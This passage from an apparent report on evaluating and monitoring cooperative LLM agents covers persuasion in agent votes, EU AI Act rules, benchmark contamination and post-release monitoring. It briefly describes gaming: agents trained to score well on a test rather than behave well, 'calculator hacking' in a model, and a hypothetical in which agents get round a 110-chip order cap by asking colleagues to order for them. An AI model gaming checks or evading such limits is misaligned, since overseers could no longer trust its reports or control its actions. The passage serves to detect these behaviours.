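The last of these is the easiest to overlook. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of five agents that discuss each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma against another team and then vote on their move. In stories that were new to the agents, teams of five unmodified Qwen models cooperated 24.8% of the time. When one of the five was a copy trained to argue for cooperation, the rate rose to 62.2%. When the trained agent could announce its vote but not give reasons, the rate was only 38%, so most of the effect came from persuasion. An agent that argued well for hoarding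 might have the opposite effect. Tewolde and colleagues likewise report that cooperation from repeated play deteriorated drastically when the co-players varied.

European law has a similar rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The AI Act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation keeps using the system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on these provisions, and that a system can move into a higher risk class when somebody uses it for a new purpose, even if its code stays the same. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the duties for systems in areas such as employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement are now due to apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Ordering chips is not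 one of the listed areas, so the purchasing firm would probably have to set its own rule.

Approval should also have an expiry date, since the warehouse can change while the agents stay the same. A new product might raise demand, or a supplier might start delivering every two weeks. The firm can detect slower changes by comparing each month's orders with those from the first weeks after release. Reid and colleagues recommend such historical baselines for detecting declining performance.

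### Training to the test

If customers choose agents by their cooperation score, developers have a reason to train agents to score well. A higher score may then mean that the agents behave better, or only that they have learned to do well on the test.

Hsing and colleagues show that training on a single game can greatly increase cooperation, and that the effect can carry over to another game. They had a stronger model play 10,000 games, kept examples in which it cooperated and argued for the common good, and trained the smaller Qwen model on them. They then put 100 trained agents into Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents must trade sugar and spice to survive. Although instructed to exploit others, the trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents with the same instructions. Among the trained agents, 85% avoided starvation, compared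 with 13% of the untrained agents.

These agents clearly learned more than the answers to one game. But the researchers selected training examples in which the agent cooperated regardless of what its opponent did, and removed those with retaliatory reasoning. This training could also make an agent easy to exploit. The Sugarscape comparison can't rule this out, because the trained agents in it met only one another. A firm that bought such an agent for its high score might find that it gives way to every demanding supplier.

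Held-back scenarios can show whether an improvement is limited to the published test, as Smith and colleagues suspected in the Concordia contest. Three tests of other abilities allow a more direct comparison of public and private questions, and the results are mixed.

| Test | What it measures | Difference between public and private questions |
|---|---|---|
| *GIM* (2026) | Tasks that combine several mental abilities | Almost none: the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.97 across 47 model configurations |
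| *MCP-Atlas* (2026) | Use of software tools | From 0.8 points lower to 9.6 points higher on the public half |
| *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) | Filters that should block harmful requests | From 6.5 to 57.2 points higher on public prompts |

The largest gap belongs to Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall in that study. A buyer who relied only on the ranking would have chosen the filter whose score was least likely to hold up on new prompts. Memorised questions may not be the only cause. The 145 private prompts hid harmful requests in a context, while many of the 1,300 public ones were openly harmful, so the private ones were probably harder. *MCP-Atlas* treats its gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof that models had seen the questions. To make such a comparison clearer, evaluators of a cooperation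 score should write all the scenarios first and then choose at random which to publish.

Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold the secret part and control access to it. Even then, developers can train on anything that resembles it, so evaluators need to replace scenarios regularly and include some with a different structure. Hsing and colleagues' new stories, for example, kept the payoffs of the training game, while Sugarscape tested the agents under quite different rules. A cooperation test could add partners who break promises, which would expose agents that have learned to cooperate with everyone.

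Monitoring in real use covers what the secret scenarios miss, if it checks more than the published score. After a release, Williams and colleagues also search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. They report that their search method would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The purchasing firm could have someone read a random sample of its agents' messages each month and ask the factories and the supplier about problems. If agents trained to stay below 110 chips started asking colleagues to order for them, the messages would reveal this even though the weekly totals looked perfect.
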